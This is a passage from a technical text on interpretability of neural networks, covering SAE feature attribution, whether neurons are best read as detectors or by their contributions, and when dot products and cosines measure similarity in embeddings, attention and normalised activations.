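The network may also not use a feature that a unit tracks. In Anthropic's J-lens experiments, researchers built a vector for each concept by recording the residual stream just before Claude answered a request to talk about that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a combination of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they used it to replace the item represented in the model, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. The rate was 5% for the remainder, rescaled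 to the same size, and 88% for pure J-lens vectors.

More than 90% of the concept's vector had almost no influence on what the model named, although an outside observer might well have used it to recognise the concept. The test favours the J-lens part, since the researchers defined J-lens vectors by their effect on words. The rest of the vector may have other effects. In another test, Claude used a grammatical property without preparing to name it. It correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared among the top J-lens readings of the passage only when the question was about the part of speech.

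In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined the difference between SAE features that detect a behaviour and those that cause it. Researchers usually find the features behind a behaviour by looking for activations that vary with it, then try to change the behaviour by adding or removing those features. In the paper's opening example, Gemma-2-9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a standard importance method ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although doing so altered the activations only a quarter as much. Guo, Li and Chen chose this example afterwards because it showed a contrast, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

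They also proved that analyzing observed activations and outputs cannot, in general, determine how changing an activation would affect the output. Suppose the first coordinate, x₁, varies across the observed inputs, but the second, x₂, is always 0. The functions 2x₁ and 2x₁ + 5x₂ then fit every observation equally well. But adding 1 to x₂ leaves the first function's output unchanged and raises the second function's output by 5. Correlations, statistical tests and trained classifiers give the same results for both functions, so they cannot predict this effect.

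For a model whose weights are available, the slopes supply the missing information. If F(h) is the model's output given activations h, and an intervention changes h by Δ, its average effect is approximately

E[Δ·∇F(h)],

where ∇F is the gradient, the list of slopes of F in each direction, and E is an average over prompts. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for a prompt. The researchers compared this quantity, the intervention's attribution, with a prediction from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the relation between a feature's activation and the output.

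The two can differ because the response is curved, so a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's local response. They can also differ when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts, as happens when researchers remove a feature that is active only sometimes. And a probe's estimate for one feature can include the effects of others that vary with it. If 100 features always rise together and each adds 0.01 to the output, a probe on any one of them will show the output rising by 1 when that feature rises, even though changing that feature alone adds only 0.01.

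The measured differences were about as large as those in this invented example. Across four combinations of a language model and an SAE, the probe's coefficient was typically tens to hundreds of times larger than the attribution. When the group removed single features and the output changed, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. The probe did so in 17–35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that the probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature active only on earlier tokens.

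Gradients reliably describe only small changes. The attribution closely matched the effects of small steering steps, and it was still more accurate than the probe for steps as large as a feature's highest observed activation. The experiments used small groups of closely matched prompts, with at most eleven per group for evaluation, so the observed activations covered very few directions. More varied data would give a researcher more evidence from activations. Even so, Guo and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including one by Arad and colleagues in 2025, which found that evidence from a feature's activations and evidence from its effects rarely coincide.

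### What the output side leaves out

A defender of the detector view can accept all of this and still argue that a unit's contribution is only half of its explanation. Suppose two neurons have the same output vector, which promotes "John", but one fires on passages about password cracking and the other on passages about the Gospels. Their output vectors alone would not distinguish them, yet silencing the first would impair the model's predictions about software and not its predictions about the Bible. Similarly, the output vector of the " an" neuron shows that it promotes " an", but we have to examine the neuron's input to answer the more interesting question of how the model predicts that the next word will begin with a vowel.

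To interpret a neuron's contribution to a later neuron, we need to know what the later neuron responds to. If the later neuron has input weights w, an earlier neuron with activation a and output weights u adds roughly a(w·u) to its pre-activation, apart from normalisation. This tells us the size and sign of the effect, but not its meaning. We can state what a token means without interpreting other units, so the contribution view is well supported where it traces effects to the output. Elsewhere it depends on an account of what other units detect.

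In practice, researchers who favour the contribution view study both a neuron's inputs and its outputs. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activated them as well as by what they added, and Tigges and colleagues trace both the earlier neurons that drive a neuron and the later ones that use its output. The need for both is especially clear with a backdoor, because researchers may learn what the model will do from the output vectors of the neurons involved, but they can find the trigger only from the input side.

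## When a dot product measures similarity

People describe dot products as similarity scores whichever of the four views they hold. Similarity can mean that two vectors lie close together or that they point in nearly the same direction. A dot product measures neither directly, but two identities connect it to both:

|x − w|² = |x|² + |w|² − 2 w·x

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

If the norms are the same for every pair we compare, a larger dot product always means a smaller distance and a larger cosine. If the norms vary, the dot product can make another vector seem more similar to w than w itself. For example, the dot product of 2w and w is twice the dot product of w with itself.

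### Equal norms

Suppose a unit has the weights w = (1, 0), and we want to know which of three inputs is most similar to them.

| Input | Dot product with w | Cosine with w | Distance from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 0.71 | 3.61 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.2 |

The dot product is largest for (3, 3), the cosine is largest for (0.5, 0) and the distance is smallest for (1, 0.2). If every input x has the same norm r, the cosine is w·x / (r|w|) and the squared distance is r² + |w|² − 2 w·x. Only w·x varies between inputs in these formulas, so all three measures rank the inputs in the same order of similarity.

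If we instead compare several units on one input, the input's norm stays the same, but the weight vectors need equal norms. The table also illustrates this case if we take (1, 0) as the input and the three rows as weight vectors. A language model's output layer makes this kind of comparison when it scores every token against the same final vector. A token whose output embedding has a large norm can outscore a token whose embedding is closer in direction to the final vector.

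A suitable bias can make up for unequal weight norms. Rearranging the first identity gives

|x − w|² = |x|² − 2 (w·x − |w|²/2).

If every unit has the bias −|w|²/2, the unit with the largest pre-activation is therefore the one whose weight vector is closest to the input. For the three weight vectors in the table, the pre-activations are −6, 0.375 and 0.48. The largest belongs to (1, 0.2), which is also the closest to the input. The unit that computed log-odds for the pattern m = (2, 1) had this bias.

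Comparing any unit with any input requires equal norms among the units and among the inputs. If all the norms are 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that this is twice the "cosine distance", 1 − cos θ, so a nearest-neighbour search gives the same results with either.

### Inputs after normalisation

The root mean square of a vector's entries is |x|/√d, where d is the number of entries, so the RMSNorm layer before each MLP turns x into

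x̂ = √d x / |x|,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The norm of x̂ is always √d. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes this step as a projection onto a sphere.

RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that the results lie on an ellipsoid, so their norms differ between directions. We can recover equal norms by moving the gains into the weights. Write g for the list of gains and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. Then

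w·(g⊙x̂) = (w⊙g)·x̂ = √d |w⊙g| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w⊙g and x. Everything in front of the cosine is constant for a given neuron, so its pre-activation is a constant times a cosine, plus the bias if there is one.

The cosine is between the input and w⊙g, not w. If w = (1, 1) and the gains are 2 and 0.5, the neuron responds most strongly to inputs along (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of only 0.86 with w. The constant multiplying the cosine, √d times the norm of w⊙g, also differs between neurons. The smallest LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 dimensions, so √d is 64. At that size, a pre-activation of 6.4 means a cosine of 0.1 if w⊙g has norm 1, but 0.05 if it has norm 2. We can therefore use raw pre-activations to rank inputs for one neuron, but not to tell which of two neurons matches an input better.

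A gated neuron multiplies two such terms. If c₁ and c₂ are the constants for its gate and input weights, its activation is

SiLU(c₁ cos θ₁) × c₂ cos θ₂.

When the gate's pre-activation is well above zero, SiLU hardly changes it and the activation is roughly c₁c₂ cos θ₁ cos θ₂. Cosines of 0.4 and 0.1 then give the same activation as cosines of 0.2 and 0.2. The input that maximises this product lies halfway between the two weight directions. For any input between them,

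cos θ₁ cos θ₂ = ½ [cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂)],

where θ₁ + θ₂ is the fixed angle between the directions, and cos(θ₁ − θ₂) is largest when the two angles are equal. If the directions are at right angles, the best input has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. A gated activation therefore measures how well the input matches two directions jointly, which can differ from how closely it resembles either.

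Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that this subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). For example, (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) both become multiples of (−1, 0, 1), so LayerNorm gives them the same output although their cosine is 0.95. RMSNorm would keep them distinct. With LayerNorm, a pre-activation is still a constant times a cosine plus a bias, but the cosine is taken after subtracting each vector's mean from x and w⊙g, which makes it the ordinary correlation between their entries. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm's success comes from the rescaling.

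### The choice of coordinates

Norms and angles depend on the coordinates in which a network stores its vectors, and sometimes those coordinates are arbitrary. Take any invertible matrix T. Replace every input x by Tx and every weight vector w by T⁻ᵀw, where T⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of T. Then

(T⁻ᵀw)·(Tx) = wᵀT⁻¹Tx = w·x,

so every unit has the same pre-activation as before. But the dot product of two inputs x and y changes from xᵀy to xᵀ(TᵀT)y, and the dot product of two weight vectors v and w changes from vᵀw to vᵀ(TᵀT)⁻¹w. These stay the same for all vectors only if TᵀT is the identity matrix, which means that T is a rotation or reflection. Cosines also survive a uniform change of scale, but *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) shows that uneven stretching generally changes them.

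| | Original | Second input coordinate ÷ 10 | Second input coordinate × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 10) |
| Second input | (1, −1) | (1, −0.1) | (1, −10) |
| Weights | (2, 3) | (2, 30) | (2, 0.3) |
| Pre-activations | 5 and −1 | 5 and −1 | 5 and −1 |
| Cosine of the two inputs | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |

The three versions make identical predictions, but the two inputs appear unrelated in one, almost the same in another and almost opposite in the third.

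*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that activation vectors and weight vectors are different kinds of object, although computers store both as lists of numbers. It proves that no rule for converting one into the other is consistent under every change of coordinates. To convert between them, we first have to choose an inner product, which defines length and angle. Researchers who take the cosine between a classifier's weights and a steering vector make this choice, often without stating it.

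Fewer transformations of a transformer's residual stream leave the network's computation unchanged. RMSNorm divides each vector by its norm, and a matrix T that stretches some directions more than others changes the norms of different vectors by different factors. Once we move the gains into the weights, in general only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the computation unchanged. These preserve cosines, so the cosine between two residual stream vectors is well defined for a given model, although that alone does not show that it tracks similarity of meaning.

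### Word vectors and recommendations

Word embeddings have much more freedom. The algorithms word2vec and GloVe learn two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context for other words. Kenyon-Dean (2019), in *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, shows that both algorithms train the dot product of a word vector and a context vector to approximate a variant of their pointwise mutual information,

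log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))],

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together. If two words occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the target is log 10, or about 2.3.

The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe contain only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, which measure association. "Computational" and "linguistics" are probably strongly associated in a textbook on language processing, although they mean different things. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar associations, and people find them by comparing two word vectors. Kenyon-Dean describes an early system that represented each word by its co-occurrence counts, in which the nearest neighbours of "cardboard" were "plastic", "rubber" and "glass".

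The objective therefore allows any change of coordinates that leaves those products the same. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, tested how much this matters by comparing cosines with human similarity ratings for the word pairs in the WordSim-353 test. Rescaling each of the 300 coordinates to maximise agreement raised the rank correlation from 0.60 to 0.68 for GloVe and from 0.70 to 0.80 for word2vec, although the fit to the training text did not change.

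They tuned 300 numbers on the same pairs that they used for scoring, so the higher scores are not evidence of better embeddings, and they themselves warned about overfitting. Their other result is more favourable to ordinary cosines. Most random changes of coordinates lowered GloVe's score, which suggests that training finds better coordinates than a random choice would, even though the objective does not require it.

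Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derived the same freedom for matrix factorisation, a method for recommending films or products. The model starts from a matrix X that records which users chose which items. It learns two matrices, A and B, and approximates X by XABᵀ. Each row of XA is a user's vector, each row of B is an item's vector, and their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large values, and developers commonly use one of two penalties:

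λ|ABᵀ|² or λ(|XA|² + |B|²).

Let D be a diagonal matrix, which rescales each coordinate separately. Replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves ABᵀ unchanged, so the predictions and the penalty on the product stay the same, but the cosines between items change.

Penalising the user and item vectors separately fixes the scale of each coordinate. Suppose a user's vector has 4 in one coordinate and an item's vector has 1, which adds 4 to the prediction. Changing both numbers to 2 still adds 4 but lowers the sum of their squares from 17 to 8. Steck and colleagues show that, with separate penalties, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines.

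When the penalty applies to the product and there are as many dimensions as items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Each item is then similar only to itself, yet the recommendations are as good as before. Another permitted choice gives quite different similarities. Steck and colleagues note that models trained with this penalty predicted held-out data better in earlier experiments, so a developer who chooses a model for its accuracy may end up with arbitrary cosines.

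They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. The cosines between the 50-dimensional item vectors varied greatly across reasonable choices of D. They expected deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their derivations cover only linear models. They did not claim that the unique cosines from the separate penalties are the best measure of similarity.

### Training on cosine

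One remedy is to train the model on the measure we intend to use. In a reply to Steck and colleagues, Bouhsine argues that the problem comes from training on dot products and then measuring cosines. If training keeps every item vector at norm 1, that constraint rules out most rescalings. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the cosine already divides by their norms. For example, the inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 both before and after normalising.

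Bouhsine's proof that the constraint removes every rescaling has a gap. Take the item vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have norm 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have norm 1 but a cosine of 0.5. Dividing the user vectors' coordinates by the same factors keeps the predictions unchanged. When many item vectors point in varied directions, no uneven rescaling keeps all their norms at 1, so the constraint should still work in most practical cases.

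Training on cosine also has the drawback that it cannot teach a model to store information in a vector's length. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) examines this drawback in text search, where a model compares a query with many documents. Normalising only the query doesn't change the ranking of documents, since it scales every score by the same factor. Normalising the documents can change the ranking, and it discards whatever the lengths of their vectors represented, which on the amount view could be how much of a feature is present.

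As another remedy, Steck and colleagues suggest comparing predictions instead of embeddings. Two users are then similar if the model predicts similar choices for them across all items. These predictions are the rows of XABᵀ, which do not depend on D.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whitening transforms existing embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It subtracts the mean from each vector and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The dot product of two whitened vectors is xᵀΣ⁻¹y, where x and y are the original vectors with the mean subtracted.

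An invertible matrix T cannot change this value. If every vector is multiplied by T, the covariance becomes TΣTᵀ, and

(Tx)ᵀ(TΣTᵀ)⁻¹(Ty) = xᵀΣ⁻¹y.

In the example of the shrunken coordinate, suppose the full set of inputs was originally (±1, ±1), with all four sign combinations equally common. Shrinking the second coordinate reduces its variance from 1 to 0.01. Whitening then multiplies that coordinate by 10, which returns the cosine of the example's two inputs from 0.98 to 0.

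A well-defined similarity is not necessarily a better one. When Carrington and colleagues applied a closely related constraint to their word vectors, the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 rose from 0.60 to 0.64 for GloVe but fell from 0.70 to 0.65 for word2vec. Whitening also gives rare, low-variance directions as much weight as common ones, and its results depend on which vectors we use to estimate Σ.

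Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a reason for whitening a language model's output embeddings. The probability of a token with output embedding e is proportional to exp(e·h), where h is the final vector. Training depends on e and h only through these probabilities, so it does not favour any particular inner product. For example, in a model with a final normalisation layer, doubling one of the layer's gains and halving the corresponding coordinate of every output embedding leaves all the token scores unchanged but changes the cosines between the embeddings.

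Park and colleagues proposed choosing an inner product that matches the structure of language. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Sex and language are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female with English or French. Changing from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, since a word cannot undergo both changes. A causal inner product makes the directions for separable concepts orthogonal.

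If M is the matrix of the inner product, and p and q are the directions for two separable concepts, this requires pᵀMq = 0. Park and colleagues show that Mp is then the vector to add to h to change the first concept without changing the second. They also assume that knowing whether a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French, for example, reveals little about whether it is male or female. In symbols, this makes the dot products of Mp and Mq with a random output embedding uncorrelated, so

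pᵀMΣMq = 0,

where Σ is the covariance of the output embeddings across the vocabulary. If M = Σ⁻¹, then MΣM = M and the two conditions become the same. This choice is equivalent to whitening the output embeddings. It is not the only one that satisfies the conditions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for preferring it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested the causal inner product on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from pairs such as "king" and "queen". Most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. Surprisingly, most were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, but the direction from common to rare words had large ordinary dot products with many concepts that should be separable from it. Whitening made these much smaller. In another model, Gemma-2B, the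 ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal inner product still did. Adding the vector Mp for male-to-female to the final vector after "Long live the" also changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence on its own, because random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Golechha and colleagues raised this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, and also argued that whitening can produce orthogonality by itself. Related concepts, such as different verb endings, did have sizeable inner products, which is stronger evidence.

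Later researchers have still found whitening useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on output embeddings learned no meaningful features without whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to measure how separately a model represents different languages.

The inventors of the causal inner product have since proposed a different approach. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that two final vectors should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. For a small change δ in h, the difference between the two probability distributions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

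½ δᵀ Cov(e | h) δ,

where Cov(e | h) is the covariance of the output embeddings, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Whitening uses one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, but here the matrix depends on the context. If the model is choosing between two tokens at even odds, a small change in the difference between their scores matters about 25 times as much by this measure as it does when one token already has a probability of 99%.

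This corrects a weakness in the earlier experiments, many of which measured differences between token scores, even though the same difference can have very different effects on the probabilities. In experiments with Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, steering based on the new geometry changed unrelated predictions less than adding a classifier's weights to h. But the method applies directly only where softmax turns the vectors into probabilities, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the intermediate layers, where most neurons are, to future research.

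### Comparing two units

Two units can have orthogonal weight vectors and still have highly correlated pre-activations. For example, if the two entries of the input have a correlation of 0.9, then the pre-activations of units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) also have a correlation of 0.9, even though the cosine of their weights is zero.

If the inputs have covariance Σ, the covariance between the pre-activations of units with weights v and w is vᵀΣw. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two pre-activations gives their correlation, which doesn't depend on the choice of input coordinates. This formula uses Σ, as does Haufe's conversion of a filter into a pattern, whereas comparing two inputs by whitening uses Σ⁻¹. The cosine of v and w equals the correlation for all weight vectors only if the input entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

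The dot product of two neurons' output vectors shows whether their contributions to the residual stream reinforce or cancel each other. But vectors that point in quite different directions can have the same effect on the choice between two tokens. Suppose again that the output embeddings of " an" and " a" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of only 0.45, but at an activation of 1 each raises the log-odds of " an" over " a" by 2. To compare neurons' effects on the output, we can list how much each one adds to every token's score, subtract each list's average because it doesn't affect the softmax, and take the cosine of the two lists. For neurons that act through later layers, we need a method that includes those layers, such as the J-lens.

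### Queries and keys

Attention heads, which move information between tokens, also rely on dot products. A head multiplies one token's vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and multiplies another token's vector y by a matrix W_K to get a key k. Their dot product is the attention score,

q·k = xᵀW_QᵀW_K y.

Softmax turns the attention scores into the proportions in which the first token receives information from the others. A score need not measure how similar two tokens are, though people often describe it that way. It can differ between the two directions, and it can be low between a token and itself, where a similarity measure would be high. For example, if W_QᵀW_K is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], the score from x = (1, 0) to y = (0, 1) is 1, the score from y to x is 0, and the score of either token with itself is 0.

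The cosine between two keys depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by its inverse transpose leaves all the attention scores unchanged. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but such a change can make it 0.98 or −0.98 without altering the function the model computes. Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues show that RoPE allows fewer such changes, but we can still rescale each pair separately. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0, which becomes 0.98 if we shrink the second pair tenfold.

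This can matter in practice. KeyDiff, a 2025 method, saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it works well, but they point out that it could discard different tokens from two models with identical behaviour. They accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its key cosines are facts about that model, but think researchers should check that the same geometry recurs across training runs before drawing more general conclusions from it.

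They also propose a measure that avoids the problem. The squared distance between two keys is

E[(q·k₁ − q·k₂)²],

the average squared change in the attention score if one key replaced the other, taken over the queries that the model really produces. It depends only on attention scores, so changing the coordinates has no effect on it. If every query lies along (1, 0), the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are interchangeable and the distance is zero. If the queries are all (0, 1), the same two keys give scores of 1 and −1, and the distance is 2.

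### Common uses of the dot product

| Vectors compared | What the dot product means | What makes it a similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and input | The unit's pre-activation before any bias | Equal input norms when ranking inputs for one unit; equal weight norms when ranking units for one input |
| Two inputs | Their overlap in the current coordinates | Equal norms, plus coordinates fixed by the architecture, by training on cosine or by whitening |
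| Two input-weight vectors | The overlap of their weights, which can differ from how alike the units' responses are | Weighting by the input covariance and dividing by the standard deviations, which gives the correlation of the pre-activations |
| Two output vectors | Whether their contributions reinforce or cancel in the residual stream | Comparing their effects on token scores or later units |
| Query and key | The score that determines how much one token draws on another | Query and key matrices that treat both tokens alike, and equal norms |

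## What cosine similarity has shown in trained networks

Cosine similarity can be a poor guide to meaning. Researchers have tested it by comparing cosines from trained networks with human judgements and with the cosines of unrelated words. The second comparison matters because a cosine of 0.6 can indicate strong similarity in one network and none in another.

### The random baseline

Random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The squared entries of a random vector of norm 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so each squared entry averages 1/d. The vector's cosine with any fixed direction is its component along that direction, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, or about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

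By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations above zero, and fewer than one random pair in ten billion would reach it. But two vectors with that cosine are only weakly similar. They are 84 degrees apart, and the part of one that lies along the other makes up only 1% of its squared length. Searching through many vectors also calls for a higher threshold, because the largest cosine between one vector and 100,000 random ones is typically about 0.07.

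The baseline assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose instead that every vector is the sum of a common vector of norm m and an individual vector of norm 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two vectors have a cosine of ρ, the whole vectors have a cosine of

(m² + ρ) / (m² + 1).

With m = 1/3, unrelated vectors (ρ = 0) have a cosine of 0.1, the same value that was very improbable for random directions. With m = 3, unrelated vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and a pair with ρ = 0.5 has a cosine of 0.95. Subtracting 0.9 from both cosines gives 0 for the unrelated pair but only 0.05 for the related pair. Subtracting the common vector from every vector before taking the cosines recovers both values of ρ, 0 and 0.5.

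### Words crowded into a cone

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that vectors in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, occupied a narrow cone in every layer but one. Unlike word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector, these models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, depending on the sentence. Ethayarajh ran sentences through each model and took the average cosine between randomly chosen words in each layer. If the vectors' directions were evenly spread, this average would be about zero. It was near zero only in ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

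Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting each layer's average cosine between random words, which can reverse a conclusion. Two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 look nearly identical, but if random words in that layer average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than unrelated words. After the correction, occurrences of the same word in GPT-2's last layer were hardly more alike than random words. Ethayarajh used the correction to compare averages between layers, and it works for that purpose. It cannot change which pairs within a layer are most similar, because it subtracts the same number from every pair's cosine.

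### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few dimensions. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|), so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. They did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in BERT, GPT-2 and the similar models RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. In two of XLNet's layers, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In its final layer, the values in one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. A value of 180 adds 32,400 to a vector's squared length, while the other 767 dimensions together add only about 460.

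A dimension with a large, constant value would push all the cosines towards 1 without changing their order much, but the "rogue dimensions" often varied a great deal as well. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most to the cosines and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions could explain.

| Vectors | Explained without the top dimension | Explained without the top three |
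|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, final layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, final layer | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa, final layer | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, final layer | 3% | 2% |
| word2vec | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 99% | 95% |

In XLNet's final layer, one of the 768 dimensions almost entirely determined the cosine. This would be reasonable if the model relied mainly on that dimension. An experiment tested this by setting each dimension to zero in turn and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the "rogue dimensions" that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its influence on the predictions was smaller in BERT. Many of the rogue dimensions responded to full stops or to the first position in the input.

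The most successful correction was to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. On four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, this improved agreement with the ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions still had far more variance than the rest. After standardising, final layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers, which suggests that the loss of information about word meaning that earlier researchers had reported in final layers came largely from the use of cosine similarity.

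Standardising is a change of coordinates, like whitening but simpler. Its success means that the coordinates set by a transformer's architecture are not necessarily the best for comparing meanings.

### Frequent words

Cosines also depend on how common a word is. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, tested this on sentence pairs that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound travelling over water. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. In BERT, the cosine between the word's two embeddings was lower for more frequent words, even among pairs with the same meaning and after allowing for how many senses each word has. The researchers counted a pair as "same meaning" if its cosine was above 0.8, a cut-off they had tuned on the training examples.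 Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but the cosine rule classified only 25% that way.

Frequent words may have lower cosines with other words because their occurrences are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, the group took ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere that contained all ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The group showed in two dimensions how a larger sphere could lower a word's cosines with other words, but acknowledged that this does not explain why occurrences of the same frequent word are less similar to each other. Adding frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosines helped little. In a second set of word pairs, it raised the explained variance from 44.3% to 44.6%.

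In *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) attributed the underestimation to the vectors' norms. They averaged BERT's vectors over all the occurrences of a word and found that the average vector was longer for frequent words. Length alone cannot lower a cosine, so their correction, which reduces the norms of frequent words in the formula, is better understood as a bonus for frequency. If a word's log-frequency is 10 above the formula's reference value, a cosine of 0.51 between two of its occurrences becomes 0.56, just over their "same meaning" cut-off of 0.545. A vector's score with itself would be 1.09, so the result is no longer a cosine. On new examples, the correction raised the share of same-meaning pairs found from 75% to 84%, but the share of "same meaning" answers that were correct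 fell from 64% to 61%. They tested it on one model and one dataset.

Vectors from the older algorithms have a different bias. The 2016 paper *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* warns that words of similar frequency are closer together than their meanings justify.

These studies of cones, rogue dimensions and frequency used language models from 2018 and 2019. Models from 2025 and 2026 differ in size, training and normalisation, so the results do not establish how large the distortions are in them. The measurements are easy to repeat on any model whose activations are available. A reported cosine is hard to interpret without at least the average cosine for random pairs.

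### What the discarded length carries

Cosine similarity discards a vector's length, which in word2vec reflects how informative the word is about the words near it. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, measured this information gain as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of words found near a given word and the distribution in the whole corpus. In a corpus of 17 million words, it was 0.04 for "the", which reveals almost nothing about which words are nearby, and 10.24 for the dolphin genus "stenella", which narrows them down a great deal. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, information gain explained 83% of the variance in the squared length of a word's vector.

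The explanation uses an approximation that Park and colleagues applied to language models, in which a small change δ in a vector changes the predicted distribution by about ½ δᵀGδ, where G is the covariance of the context vectors. Here δ is the difference between a word's vector and the average word vector, which approximately predicts the corpus as a whole. A word's information gain is therefore about half its squared distance from the average word vector, in coordinates adjusted by G. The derivation assumes perfect training and either word2vec's training method or a softmax output. Oyama and colleagues found that the relation held only approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2.

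Part of the pattern is an artefact of small samples. A word that occurs only ten times has few recorded neighbours, so it looks selective regardless of its meaning. Oyama and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the corpus, which destroys all real associations between words, and subtracted the information gain that remained. For norms, they used a quicker estimate based on words of similar frequency. The correction made the squared norm better at distinguishing proper nouns from verbs, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.66 to 0.84.

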